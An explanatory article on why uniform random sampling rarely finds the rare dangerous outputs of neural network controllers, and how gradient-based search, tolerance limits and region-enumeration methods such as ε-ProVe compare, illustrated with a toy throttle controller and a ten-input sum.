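# Why random sampling misses dangerous outputs of neural network controllers, and how optimisation finds them

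## Neural network controllers, output sets and counterexamples

A neural network controller is a learned function that reads the measured state of a physical system and chooses the next action. In a car, the state might be the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the action an acceleration. Engineers train the network from data, often by making it imitate an older controller or by rewarding good results in simulation. Nobody writes down the rule it learns, so engineers have to test it. A common test is random sampling, in which they simulate the system from randomly chosen starting conditions and look for runs that go wrong. This gives a fair picture of how the controller behaves on typical inputs, but it can miss the rare inputs on which the controller does something dangerous. Researchers have built other methods that search for those inputs.

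The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which records a yearly comparison of verification tools, describes a small controller of this kind for adaptive cruise control. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every tenth of a second, it takes in five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap to the car in front, the car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed between the two cars) and returns an acceleration command.

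### Layers, ReLU units and gradients

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(z, 0), so positive numbers stay unchanged and negative ones become zero. A ReLU is active when its input z is at least zero. As long as the same units stay active, the whole network computes a single linear formula. The formula changes when a unit switches on or off, so the network's graph is made of flat pieces joined at folds.

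An invented cruise controller, small enough to work out by hand, shows the idea. Its inputs are s, the number of metres per second by which the car falls short of its set speed (from 0 to 10), and h, the steepness of the hill in per cent (from 0 to 8). Its output is a throttle command, as a percentage of the rated maximum:

throttle = 5 × max(s, 0) + 10 × max(s + h − 12, 0)

When s = 4 and h = 2, the second unit is inactive and the command is 20 per cent. When s = 10 and h = 8, both units are active and the command is 50 + 60 = 110 per cent.

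The gradient of an output is the list of rates at which it changes as each input changes slightly. While the second unit is inactive, the gradient here is (5, 0), so another metre per second of shortfall adds five points of throttle, and a steeper hill adds none. Once the second unit is active, the gradient is (15, 10). *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for computing the gradient in networks of any depth. In each layer's weight matrix, the computer keeps the rows that belong to active units and sets the other rows to zero, then multiplies the matrices together. It can do this while it evaluates the network, so finding the gradient takes little extra computation.

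A gradient points in the direction that raises the output fastest, so it helps in finding extreme outputs. But it only describes how the output changes near the point where it is computed. At s = 4 and h = 2, the gradient is (5, 0), so it doesn't show that steepness affects the output elsewhere.

### What counts as a violation

The input space of the invented controller is the set of all permitted pairs of s and h. Its output set is everything those inputs can produce. The controller has only one output, so the output range, 0 to 110 per cent, fully describes this set. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, in this case "the throttle command never exceeds 100 per cent". The unsafe region is the set of output values that violate the specification, here every value above 100 per cent. A counterexample is a permitted input whose output violates the specification,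 such as s = 10, h = 8.

The violating inputs are those for which 15s + 10h is greater than 220. They fill a triangle in one corner that covers about 1/240 of the input space, although the unsafe region covers an eleventh of the output range. Random sampling can miss unsafe outputs because of mismatches like this one.

Dutta, Jha and colleagues note in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* that an out-of-bounds output can lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rated limit. In their earlier paper, Dutta and colleagues trained a controller with three inputs, one output and 500 neurons. They used their optimisation tool Sherlock to compute its output range for states in which every variable lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and obtained −2.68772 to 3.00263, with a tolerance of 0.001. If the motor accepted only commands between −3 and 3, a counterexample would certainly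 exist, and it would exceed the limit by less than a tenth of one per cent.

### Faults that appear only over time

A controller rarely acts once. It acts, the physical system moves, and the controller then reads a new state that its own action helped to bring about. Controller and physical system running together in this way form a closed loop. Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, in *Sherlock*, write it as a repeated function. If C is the controller and P is the model of the physical system, then

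x(t+1) = P(x(t), C(x(t)))

where x(t) is the state at step t. The inputs under test are now initial states, or disturbances such as gusts of wind that act over the whole run. The output is a trajectory, the full sequence of states, and the output set becomes the set of all reachable states or trajectories.

The cruise control benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues has a specification of this sort. The car in front brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap must be at least 10 plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. At the starting speed of about 30, that comes to roughly 52. The gap starts between 79 and 100, so every run begins safely. The specification does not rule out any single acceleration command, so a violation could come only from a series of commands that together let the gap close too far.

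Specifications can also combine conditions. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a quadcopter that must not fly above three metres when its battery is below 30 per cent. Software can turn such a specification into a number for each trajectory, called the robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the specification and negative when it does not.

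A neural network controller can perform well at individual points and still fail over a trajectory. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) trained networks to imitate the optimal controller of an unstable system with 64 state variables, and measured the error of each network's commands on 66,060 test points. Some very accurate networks still failed to stabilise the system. In one run, the system followed the optimal trajectory closely until about time 15 and then went unstable. Each error in a command alters the next state, which determines the next command, so small errors can build up over time. An average error over separate points does not measure this build-up. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) similarly notes that proving properties of a network is difficult in isolation and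 more difficult inside a feedback loop.

### Four questions about failure

"Is this controller safe?" can mean several things. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in simulation-based testing. Here x is a sequence of disturbances, f(x) is the resulting trajectory, and p(x) is how likely x is in the real environment.

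Falsification is the search for any x at all for which f(x) violates the specification. Most-likely failure analysis looks, among all such x, for the one with the largest p(x). Failure probability estimation asks for the expected value, when x follows p, of a quantity that equals 1 if f(x) violates the specification and 0 if it does not. Corso and colleagues set these tasks apart from formal verification, which is a proof that no violating x exists. On the invented throttle controller the four come out like this:

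| Task | Question | Answer for the throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Can anyone prove that no counterexample exists? | No, because the command can reach 110 per cent |
| Falsification | Can a search find a counterexample? | Yes, for instance s = 10, h = 8 |
| Most-likely failure analysis | Which counterexample is the likeliest in real driving? | Near s = 10, h = 7, if steep hills are much rarer than large shortfalls in speed |
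| Failure probability estimation | How often will the controller violate the specification? | About once in 240 inputs, if all inputs are equally likely |

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that falsification and verification differ by only a single negation, but that falsification is easier and needs fewer assumptions about the system. One counterexample proves that the system violates its specification, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the system satisfies it, because an untested input could still be a counterexample.

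For the same reason, the tools that Sasaki and colleagues compare return one of three verdicts: verified, falsified or unknown. One of them, CORA, found violations in five versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in less than a tenth of a second each. On a spacecraft docking benchmark, it ran for 95 seconds without verifying or falsifying it. The simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's calculated bound on the reachable states grew until it was too loose to prove anything.

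*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) separates finding a failure, which it calls failure search, from measuring how often failures happen, which it calls risk estimation. A failure search may stop at the first failure and may concentrate on one weak spot, but an efficient risk estimate has to cover every way in which the controller fails, each in its proper proportion. Ten counterexamples from a well-aimed search therefore show that failures exist, but on their own they do not show how often the controller fails.

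### How much the tester can see

The methods a tester can use depend on their access to the system. Corso and colleagues call a system white-box if a tester can describe it analytically or in a formal modelling language, and black-box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Grey-box systems lie in between. For the throttle controller, a white-box tester has the formula and can solve for the violating triangle directly. A black-box tester can only enter values of s and h and read the command. A grey-box tester might also get the gradient at each input tried, without seeing the formula.

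In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) work with this middle level of access. Their method needs linearisations, which are matrices that describe how the closed loop responds to small changes around a given state. Engineers' standard modelling software can supply these, so the method doesn't need the equations of the physical system or the architecture of the network. The review *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes grey-box testing similarly, as testing with some knowledge of the underlying model but without aiming for full analytical coverage.

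By the definition in Corso and colleagues' survey, having the network's weights does not by itself make a system white-box. A tester may have every weight of a network with millions of parameters and still have no practical way to reason about them. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025), which uses the survey's definition of falsification, likewise notes that black-box methods can be preferable even for a white-box system when its dynamics are too complex. Random sampling needs only black-box access, which is a good part of its appeal.

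### The argument against relying on random samples

Uniform random sampling tends to produce each kind of behaviour in proportion to the share of the input space that leads to it. Violations often lie at the extremes of the output set, which few inputs reach, so a sample can miss all of them and still look like evidence of safety. A search that uses earlier results to choose the next input, or that works from the network's equations, can find these violations with far fewer simulations.

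One argument against random sampling is that a finite sample is never complete. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, wrote that finitely many simulations "are incomplete to characterize output set". Ghosh and colleagues said that random sampling "does not provide any guarantees", since an empty result does not show that no counterexample exists. *NExG* (2022) applies the point to closed loops, where test cases "often do not generalize to the system behavior at large", and adds that a network learned from finitely many samples needs further checks outside the test suite. This argument is correct, but it applies equally to any other search that finds no counterexample, however clever the search is. Ruling out counterexamples takes a proof, or at least an assumption about how smoothly the result varies between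 the tested inputs. Ghosh and colleagues make such an assumption.

The other claim, which favours optimisation, is that random sampling can need too many tests to find rare failures. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, argued that standard random testing "can miss failures entirely" and can create "a false sense of safety". Their simulated humanoid, trained to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random test episodes, roughly as many as its training took, would give less than a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall. Corso and colleagues call random search "inefficient or even intractable" when counterexamples are rare. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues write that, to find a controller's largest error in a system with many state variables, "we should prefer optimization-based strategies over random sampling".

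The claim about computing effort depends on violations being rare, and they are not always rare. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues identified their unstable controllers using only 100 random starting states, though they placed all of these at the edge of the training region, where they expected trouble. CORA also starts most benchmarks in the 2026 comparison by simulating random runs. It then uses more computationally demanding calculations, either to confirm a violation found in a run or to attempt a proof if none was found.

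## Why random inputs rarely reach extreme outputs

### The chance of missing every violation

Suppose that a random input violates the specification with probability p. If the tester draws inputs uniformly, p is the share of the input space that the violating inputs fill. One sample misses them with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent, so the probability that N samples all miss is

(1 − p)^N

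Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, solve this formula for the number of samples a random search needs. To hit the violating set with probability at least 1 − γ, the tester needs ln γ / ln(1 − p) samples, or about −ln γ / p when p is small. A 95 per cent chance of a hit (γ = 0.05) therefore needs about 3/p samples, and a 99 per cent chance needs about 4.6/p.

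In the invented throttle controller, the probability p that a random input lands in the violating triangle is 1/240. A hundred random inputs all miss it 66 per cent of the time, and 718 inputs give a 95 per cent chance of a hit. For the simulated humanoid of Uesato and colleagues, the formula gives about 330,000 episodes. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more samples, so the number needed depends almost entirely on p.

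The value of p also depends on how the tester draws inputs. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies the same formula to game simulators that a language model wrote as code. A checker accepts a simulator if it agrees with the real game during random play. If each random trial triggers a rule with probability r, then N trials all miss an error in that rule with probability (1 − r)^N. Skilled players may trigger that rule far more often, so they can frequently encounter an error that random testing missed.

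### Ten inputs and their sum

A small example shows how tiny p can get. Ten inputs are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the output is their sum, which ranges from 0 to 10. The unsafe region is everything above 9.5, the top twentieth of that range.

Call the amount by which an input falls short of 1 its shortfall. The output exceeds 9.5 when the ten shortfalls add up to less than 0.5. With only two inputs, the pairs whose shortfalls add up to less than 0.5 would fill a triangle of area 0.5^2/2. With three, they would fill a pyramid of volume 0.5^3/6. With ten, the volume is

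0.5^10 / 10! ≈ 0.00000000027

or about 2.7 in 10 billion. The factor 0.5^10, roughly one in a thousand, is there because every input has to lie in the upper half of its range. The factor 1/10!, about one in 3.6 million, is there because the ten inputs also have to share a total shortfall of one half.

A million random samples have about a 0.03 per cent chance of hitting this corner. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 11 billion samples, or four months at a thousand simulations a second. The second column of the table gives the output level that the samples exceed once on average, and the third gives how much of the output range lies beyond that level, counting both ends.

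| Random samples | Level exceeded once on average | Share of output range beyond it, both ends | Chance of an output above 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 46% | 0.00003% |
| 1 million | 8.9 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 9.4 | 11% | 24% |
| 11 billion | 9.6 | 9% | 95% |

Increasing the number of samples from a thousand to a million raises the typical highest output only from 7.7 to 8.9. Most outputs fall near the middle of the range because many combinations of ten numbers add up to about 5 and very few add up to almost 10. The sum has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(10/12), or 0.91, so about 95 per cent of outputs lie between 3.2 and 6.8. A histogram of a thousand outputs looks like a complete bell curve, even though almost half of the range is missing.

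A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts the chance of an output above 9.5 at about 4 in 10 million, which is some 1,500 times too high. Optimisation finds the extreme output easily because the gradient is 1 for every input, so following it leads to the corner where all ten inputs equal 1.

### Uniform inputs do not give uniform outputs

The same averaging happens whenever an output adds up many independent contributions of similar size. If the output is a weighted sum of n inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, the width of its range is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, divided by √12. With equal weights, the range is √(12n) standard deviations wide, or about 11 for ten inputs and 35 for a hundred. If one weight is much larger than the rest, the output depends mostly on that input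 and spreads almost evenly over its range.

Neurons also compute weighted sums, so some of this carries over to networks, but later layers can reshape the distribution in ways that are hard to predict. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, point out that sampling initial states and parameters uniformly does not produce states spread uniformly over the reachable set. They say that calculating the resulting distribution analytically is intractable.

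Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, measured the output distribution of a trained image classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The network takes 784 pixels as inputs and outputs a single number. If every possible image is equally likely, almost all outputs lie near −55, although the outputs they found reach up to 18. Real digits from the test set scored between −20 and 12. Images that score around −20 are rarer than those near −55 by a factor of about e^2000.

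Plain random sampling could never show this, so Liu and colleagues used a random walk that counts the output values it has visited and favours the rare ones. When the walk changed pixels at random, it covered only the outputs from −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days. When it used the gradient to choose which pixels to change, it covered everything from −55 to 18 within two rounds. They checked the method on a network with 25 black-and-white pixels, where they could try all 33.6 million inputs, and its output distribution matched the true one almost exactly.

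A classifier with 784 inputs is very different from a cruise controller with five, and Liu and colleagues warn that their results hold only for the models they tested. The outputs also clustered at one end of the range this time, not in the middle. If the unsafe region had been around −55, the first random image would probably have been a counterexample. A tester usually doesn't know in advance where most outputs will fall.

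### Extremes at the corners of linear pieces

On each bounded linear piece, a ReLU network's output reaches its maximum at a corner. The largest output of the whole network therefore also occurs at a corner of some piece, as Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022) note in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*. Evaluating the network at a random input shows which units are active, and so which piece contains the input. But the input almost always lies inside the piece, where the output is lower than at the best corner.

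The chance of randomly sampling an output close to the maximum depends on the number of inputs, n. Near a corner from which the output falls in every direction, the inputs whose output is within ε of the maximum fill a volume proportional to ε^n. With ten inputs, halving ε makes that volume 1,024 times smaller. Near a smooth, rounded peak, the volume is proportional to ε^(n/2), so halving ε makes it only 32 times smaller. The sharp peaks of a ReLU network are therefore harder to hit by chance than rounded ones. A maximum or minimum is easier to hit if it stretches along a whole edge or face. For example, the throttle command is at its minimum of zero whenever s = 0, however steep the hill.

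Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about finding a controller's largest error. If F is the chance that one random test point misses the largest error by more than a chosen tolerance, then the chance that N such points all miss it is F^N. F is smaller when the error varies gently over the test region, and it approaches 1 as the region grows, which happens when the system has more state variables. The chance that every point misses still falls exponentially with N, but it falls slowly when F is close to 1.

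In the throttle controller, aYviolation requires two moderately unlikely things to happen together. A random sample must first land on the steep piece, where the second unit is active, which covers 22.5 per cent of the input space. Only one in 54 of those samples violates the limit, because the violating triangle sits in the far corner of the piece. The overall probability of a violation is therefore 1/240. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), which studies the search for failures in safety-critical systems, defines a rare failure in the same way. An input falls in some unusual set with probability δ, and a failure follows with probability ε within that set. Failures outside the set are negligible, so the overall probability is δε. If δ and ε were each one in a thousand, the failure would happen once in a million samples.

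The unusual set can be very small if the network has many pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each layer, where L layers produce 4^L linear pieces. Ten layers would cut the interval into about a million pieces, averaging one millionth in length. But the weights in this example were chosen to produce as many pieces as possible. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in randomly initialised networks the average number of pieces along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Their experiments suggest that this number stays far below the exponential maximum after training too.

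*Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that computing the exact volume of a piece belongs to a class of counting problems too hard to solve in practice for many inputs, so we can't settle the matter by measuring the pieces of a large network. The number of pieces is also the weaker part of the argument, because the ten-input sum has only one linear piece and random sampling still almost never hits its extreme corner.

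### Disturbances add an input at every time step

In closed-loop testing, even a controller with few state variables can have a high-dimensional input space, because the input often includes a disturbance that can change at every step. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes such a test on commercial driving software, which the testers treat as a black box. They add an error to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle at each time step, so one test input is a whole sequence of errors.

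Suppose a similar test of the cruise controller adds one sensor error every tenth of a second for five seconds, giving 50 inputs. If a crash requires the error to point in one particular direction at all 50 steps, and each of the two directions is equally likely, about one random run in 10^15 will meet this condition. If only 20 of the steps matter, about one run in a million will.

Real failures seldom require such precise inputs. A heavy car smooths out quick changes, so often only the sum of the errors over many steps matters. But independent errors mostly cancel. If each error is uniform between −1 and 1, the sum over 50 steps has a standard deviation of about 4, while the worst possible sum is 50. Random noise therefore tests the controller against small errors in opposite directions, and almost never against a sensor that overestimates distance for five seconds in a row.

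Random samples can cover less of the reachable set as time passes, even when no new uncertain inputs are added. Lew and Pavone trained a neural network to imitate a simple moving object with four state variables and ran it for ten steps from 100 different sets of initial states. Only the initial state was uncertain. At each step they drew the smallest convex shape around the sampled states and measured how much of the true reachable set it covered. They could calculate the true set because the system was linear. The covered share fell over time, but moving each sample one step along a gradient, away from the centre of the others, consistently increased it.

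### Random and worst-case perturbations

Another way to see the problem is to ask how far a safe input has to move to become unsafe. Researchers first worked out this distance for classifiers, where the boundary separates two labels. For the throttle controller, the boundary is the line where the command equals 100 per cent.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared two distances. The first is the length of the smallest change that moves an input across the classifier's decision boundary. The second is the radius of the largest sphere around the input on which random points stay on the original side with a chosen high probability. They proved that for linear classifiers with d inputs, the second is larger by a factor proportional to √d.

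Random inputs rarely reach extreme outputs because a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction when the number of inputs, d, is large. For a linear function with gradient w, a step of length r along the gradient changes the output by r|w|. A step of the same length in a random direction changes it by r|w| times the cosine of the angle between that direction and w. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. When d is 10,000, a random step typically has to be about 100 times as long as a step along the gradient to change the output by the same amount.

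Suppose the specification allows perturbations up to twice as long as the shortest one that causes a violation. A random perturbation of the full permitted length then causes a violation only if it points within 60 degrees of the worst direction. The chance of this is about 16 per cent for five inputs, as in the cruise controller, but below 4 in a million for a hundred inputs. A factor of only √d can therefore lead to an extremely small p.

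Networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the result still holds for curved boundaries, with somewhat wider constants, if the boundary is smooth and close to flat. They measured flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. As d grows, the proof requires a larger radius relative to the distance from the input to the boundary. The proof does not strictly cover ReLU networks, because their boundaries have folds where a ball of any size may fail to fit.

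Researchers have also studied a mixture of random and worst-case search, which picks m random directions and then finds the best perturbation that combines them. The required length falls to about √(d/m) times that of the shortest perturbation in the full d-dimensional input space, so the factor is only 10 when m is one per cent of d. This suggests that a tester can gain a lot from optimising over a small random part of the input space.

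Fawzi and colleagues checked the prediction for this mixed case on 1,000 random images for each of four networks. With m at one per cent of d, the measured lengths exceeded the prediction by 4 to 10 per cent on average. The comparison did not include fully random directions, where m equals 1, though they showed one image on which random noise had to be far more visible than the worst-case change. They did not test any controllers. The result explains why random noise is a weak test of a network with many inputs, but for a controller with five inputs it predicts a factor of only about 2.2.

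### Why grids and Latin hypercubes do not help much

Random samples leave gaps and form clusters. The simplest way to spread the points more evenly is to use a grid, but a grid with k values for each of n inputs needs k^n points. A method that puts one random point in every grid cell needs just as many. Wessing (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of a Generalized Stratified Sampling Algorithm for Hypercubes*, calls this growth "unattractive or even infeasible in high dimensions" and offers a way to divide the space into any number of cells. Testers can then choose how many points to use, but they still get only one test per cell.

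In the ten-input example, a grid with a point at the centre of each cell needs 11 values per input before the output at any point exceeds 9.5. That makes 26 billion points, more than random sampling needs for a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. Testing only the 1,024 corners of the input space finds the violation because the output is largest at the corner where every input equals 1. However, a network's extreme output can occur at a fold in the interior, and with 50 disturbance inputs there are about 10^15 corners to test.

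Unlike a grid, Latin hypercube sampling does not need more samples as the number of inputs grows. For a thousand samples, it divides the range of each input into a thousand equal intervals and puts exactly one sample in each interval. *The generalization of Latin hypercube sampling* (2015) describes it as one end of a spectrum because it spreads the points along each input separately, while a full grid of cells spreads them in all dimensions together. For each input, one of the thousand samples is certain to have a value above 0.999, but the method pairs the values at random, so it does not ensure that any sample has ten high values. For this reason, *SF-SFD* (2023) warns that studies based on Latin hypercubes may miss interactions between inputs. Researchers can optimise the pairing, but according to *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) this is practical only for relatively small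 designs.

A point picked at random from a Latin hypercube, or from a design with one random point in each of N equal cells, is uniformly distributed over the input space. The expected number of hits is therefore Np, exactly as in random sampling, and the chance of at least one hit can't be greater than Np. For a million points in the ten-input example, that limit is still about 0.03 per cent. Better spacing helps only by stopping several points from hitting the same violating set. This increases the chance of at least one hit most when Np = 1, from 63 per cent with independent samples to 100 per cent with a perfect design.

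Sobol sequences, a third option, are fixed lists of points built to fill a space evenly. Noonan and Zhigljavsky measured how much of a cube lies within a given distance of the nearest test point, and found that Sobol points have a slight advantage over random ones in ten dimensions and almost none in twenty. The advantage depends on how the number of tests compares with 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions. For between a thousand and a million tests, they count up to about 10 dimensions as small and more than 20 as high.

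Random points leave large gaps in high-dimensional spaces. With 100,000 random points in a 20-dimensional cube of side 1, a tenth of the cube still lies more than 0.87 from the nearest point. The usual large-sample formula underestimates these gaps. It predicts that 734 random points are enough to bring all but a tenth of this cube within 0.9 of a point, but about 54,000 are needed. The formula assumes that a ball around a test point lies entirely inside the cube, but in 20 dimensions most of a ball of radius 0.9 lies outside it.

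*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) reports an earlier comparison in which evenly spread sequences consistently beat uniform random search on a series of deep learning tasks. Those searches were for good training settings, and many different settings may be good enough, so the result may not carry over to a tester looking for a corner that fills a few billionths of the space.

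Moving the samples towards where extremes are likely helps more. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) shows that, under its assumptions, sampling only the boundary of the input set is enough to approximate the reachable set. In the ten-input example, drawing points uniformly from the faces of the cube makes a hit ten times as likely, but getting one still takes about a billion samples. Lew and Pavone suggest drawing disturbances from a distribution concentrated near both ends of their range, which comes closer to testing the corners.

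Sampling advice from other fields can cause a tester to miss extreme outputs. Noonan and Zhigljavsky recommend sampling from a smaller cube around the centre to get close to a target that could be anywhere in the full cube. For a thousand points in ten dimensions, the best such cube runs from 0.05 to 0.95 along each axis. The ten inputs then sum to at most 9.5, so the tester could never find the violation.

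### When random sampling is good enough

The argument against random sampling weakens quickly as the number of inputs falls. The next table repeats the sum example with different numbers of inputs, with the unsafe region always the top 5% of the output range.

| Inputs | Share of inputs that violate | Random samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | about 600 |
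| 3 | 1 in 1,800 | about 5,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 120,000 | about 370,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.7 billion | about 11 billion |

With two or three inputs, a laptop can run enough simulations in a few minutes. Five inputs are still manageable if each test only evaluates a small network, but not if each test is a one-minute simulation of a car.

The chance that a random sample reaches an extreme output depends on how many inputs affect the result, which can be far fewer than the tester varies. Statisticians call this number the effective dimension, and *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* sorts its test problems by it. If a failure depends only on the first input being above 0.95, one sample in 20 finds it, even if there are a hundred other inputs. A tester can also reduce the dimension, for example by describing a gust of wind by its strength and starting time instead of by 50 separate values. The test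 then no longer covers gusts of other shapes.

Random sampling also works well when the violating set is large. If the unsafe region in the ten-input example began at 6 instead of 9.5, about one sample in seven would violate the specification, and 21 samples would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. A badly trained controller may fail this often, in which case a more elaborate search adds little. But p is unknown before testing. A thousand random runs will very probably expose a fault that affects one per cent of inputs, but almost certainly miss one that affects one input in a million.

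## What a finite random sample can guarantee

A random test that finds no violations still puts an upper limit on how common violations can be. The limit holds for any controller with any number of inputs, and the tester does not need to know how the controller works. The limit comes from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942.

### Wilks's tolerance limits

Suppose a tester draws n random inputs and records the largest output. Now take the top 0.1 per cent of the output distribution, the outputs so high that only one random input in a thousand produces them. As with rare violations, all n samples miss this group with probability 0.999^n. If at least one sample hits it, the largest sampled output exceeds at least 99.9 per cent of the distribution. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs 0.999^n to be no more than 0.05, which gives

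n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

In general, the largest of n sampled outputs exceeds at least a share R of the distribution with probability 1 − R^n. Statisticians call this largest output a tolerance limit, and it bounds only the upper end of the range. The same 2,995 samples give only 80 per cent confidence that at least 99.9 per cent of the distribution lies between the smallest and largest outputs. Raising that confidence to 95 per cent takes about 4,740 samples.

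If 2,995 random inputs produce no violations, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one input in a thousand violates the specification. The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the test. If one input in a thousand did cause a violation, a test of this size would still find none about 5 times in 100. The samples must also be independent of the controller. If engineers find a violation, retrain the network on it and run the same 2,995 inputs again, a clean result no longer provides this guarantee.

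### The remaining 0.1 per cent

In the earlier example with ten inputs and their sum, the top 0.1 per cent of outputs starts at about 7.7. A tester with 2,995 samples will probably see an output above 7.7, but the true maximum is 10. The 0.1 per cent of inputs that produce these top outputs therefore account for 23 per cent of the output range. The tolerance limit does not show that these inputs lie near one corner of the input space, or whether their outputs stop at 8, 10 or 800. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) notes that Wilks's result gives no information about how far outputs can exceed the limit.

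Bounding how far unsampled outputs can go beyond the sampled ones requires an assumption about smoothness, usually a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If a sample lands within a distance Δ/L of the input with the most extreme output, the sample's output is within Δ of that extreme. Marzari and colleagues turn this into a formula by calculating the chance that a random input lands in a ball of radius Δ/L around that input.

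Their formula counts the whole ball, so it underestimates the number of samples needed when the extreme is at a corner of the input space. In the ten-input example, where L is √10, the formula gives 120 million samples for 95 per cent confidence of finding an output within 0.5 of the maximum. The true number is 11 billion. Only 1/1,024 of the ball lies inside the input space, and correcting for this raises the formula's answer to about 120 billion, which is safe but far too many simulations for most systems.

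They also give a tighter estimate, which extrapolates from the gaps between the most extreme samples and assumes that the tail of the output distribution has a regular shape. This assumption can fail if a ReLU network has a fold that no sample has crossed, so for these networks they propose fixing which units are active and sampling within each linear piece. This brings back the problem of reaching every piece.

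### Listing the probably safe inputs

A tester can learn more about where violations lie by calculating separate limits for many small parts of the input space. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, do this with a method called ε-ProVe. They first add a layer to the network so that a single output is negative exactly when the specification is violated. The method then works as follows:

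1. Take a box of inputs, which at the start is the whole input space, and draw 3,500 random inputs from it.
2. If every output is safe, list the box as safe. If every output is a violation, list it as unsafe.
3. If there are both, cut the box in two and test each part in the same way.
4. Stop when no boxes remain or the boxes reach a minimum size, and leave any undecided boxes off the safe list.

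With 99.9 per cent confidence, violations fill at most 0.5 per cent of every box on the safe list. A single box would need 1,379 samples for this guarantee. Each additional box adds another chance of error, so the number of samples per box must rise, but it rises slowly, and 3,250 are enough for up to 10,000 boxes.

The table shows three of the results. The exact figure for the small network took almost four hours to calculate, and the other two are estimates from a million random samples.

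| Network | Boxes listed as safe | Share of input space they cover | Share that is actually safe | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network, 2 inputs | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (estimate) | 60.6 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (estimate) | 26.9 s |

Drawing the million random samples took only 0.6 seconds for each of the two larger networks, so plain random sampling is the better choice for a tester who wants only the overall share of safe inputs. ε-ProVe takes longer, but it also lists where the safe inputs are, which engineers could use to decide where to retrain the network.

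For another navigation network and another collision-avoidance network, ε-ProVe listed the entire input space as one safe box, and a formal verification tool confirmed that neither had any violations. But 3,500 samples cannot distinguish a network with no violations from one with very few. If one input in 10,000 caused a violation, there would be a 70 per cent chance that none of the samples included one, and ε-ProVe would then list the whole space as safe.

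Marzari and colleagues also calculated the exact share of violations in each of 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had listed as safe for another small network. Two of these boxes contained violations, which filled 0.031 per cent of one and 0.049 per cent of the other. Both shares are far below the permitted 0.5 per cent.

### Checking a required probability

Some specifications allow a certain rate of failure. For example, an aircraft might be required to end up near the centreline of a taxiway at least 90 per cent of the time. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that uses random samples to check such requirements. The tester chooses the distribution of inputs, which does not have to be uniform or even bounded. For each sampled output, the software calculates a signed distance to the edge of the permitted set, negative inside the set and positive outside it.

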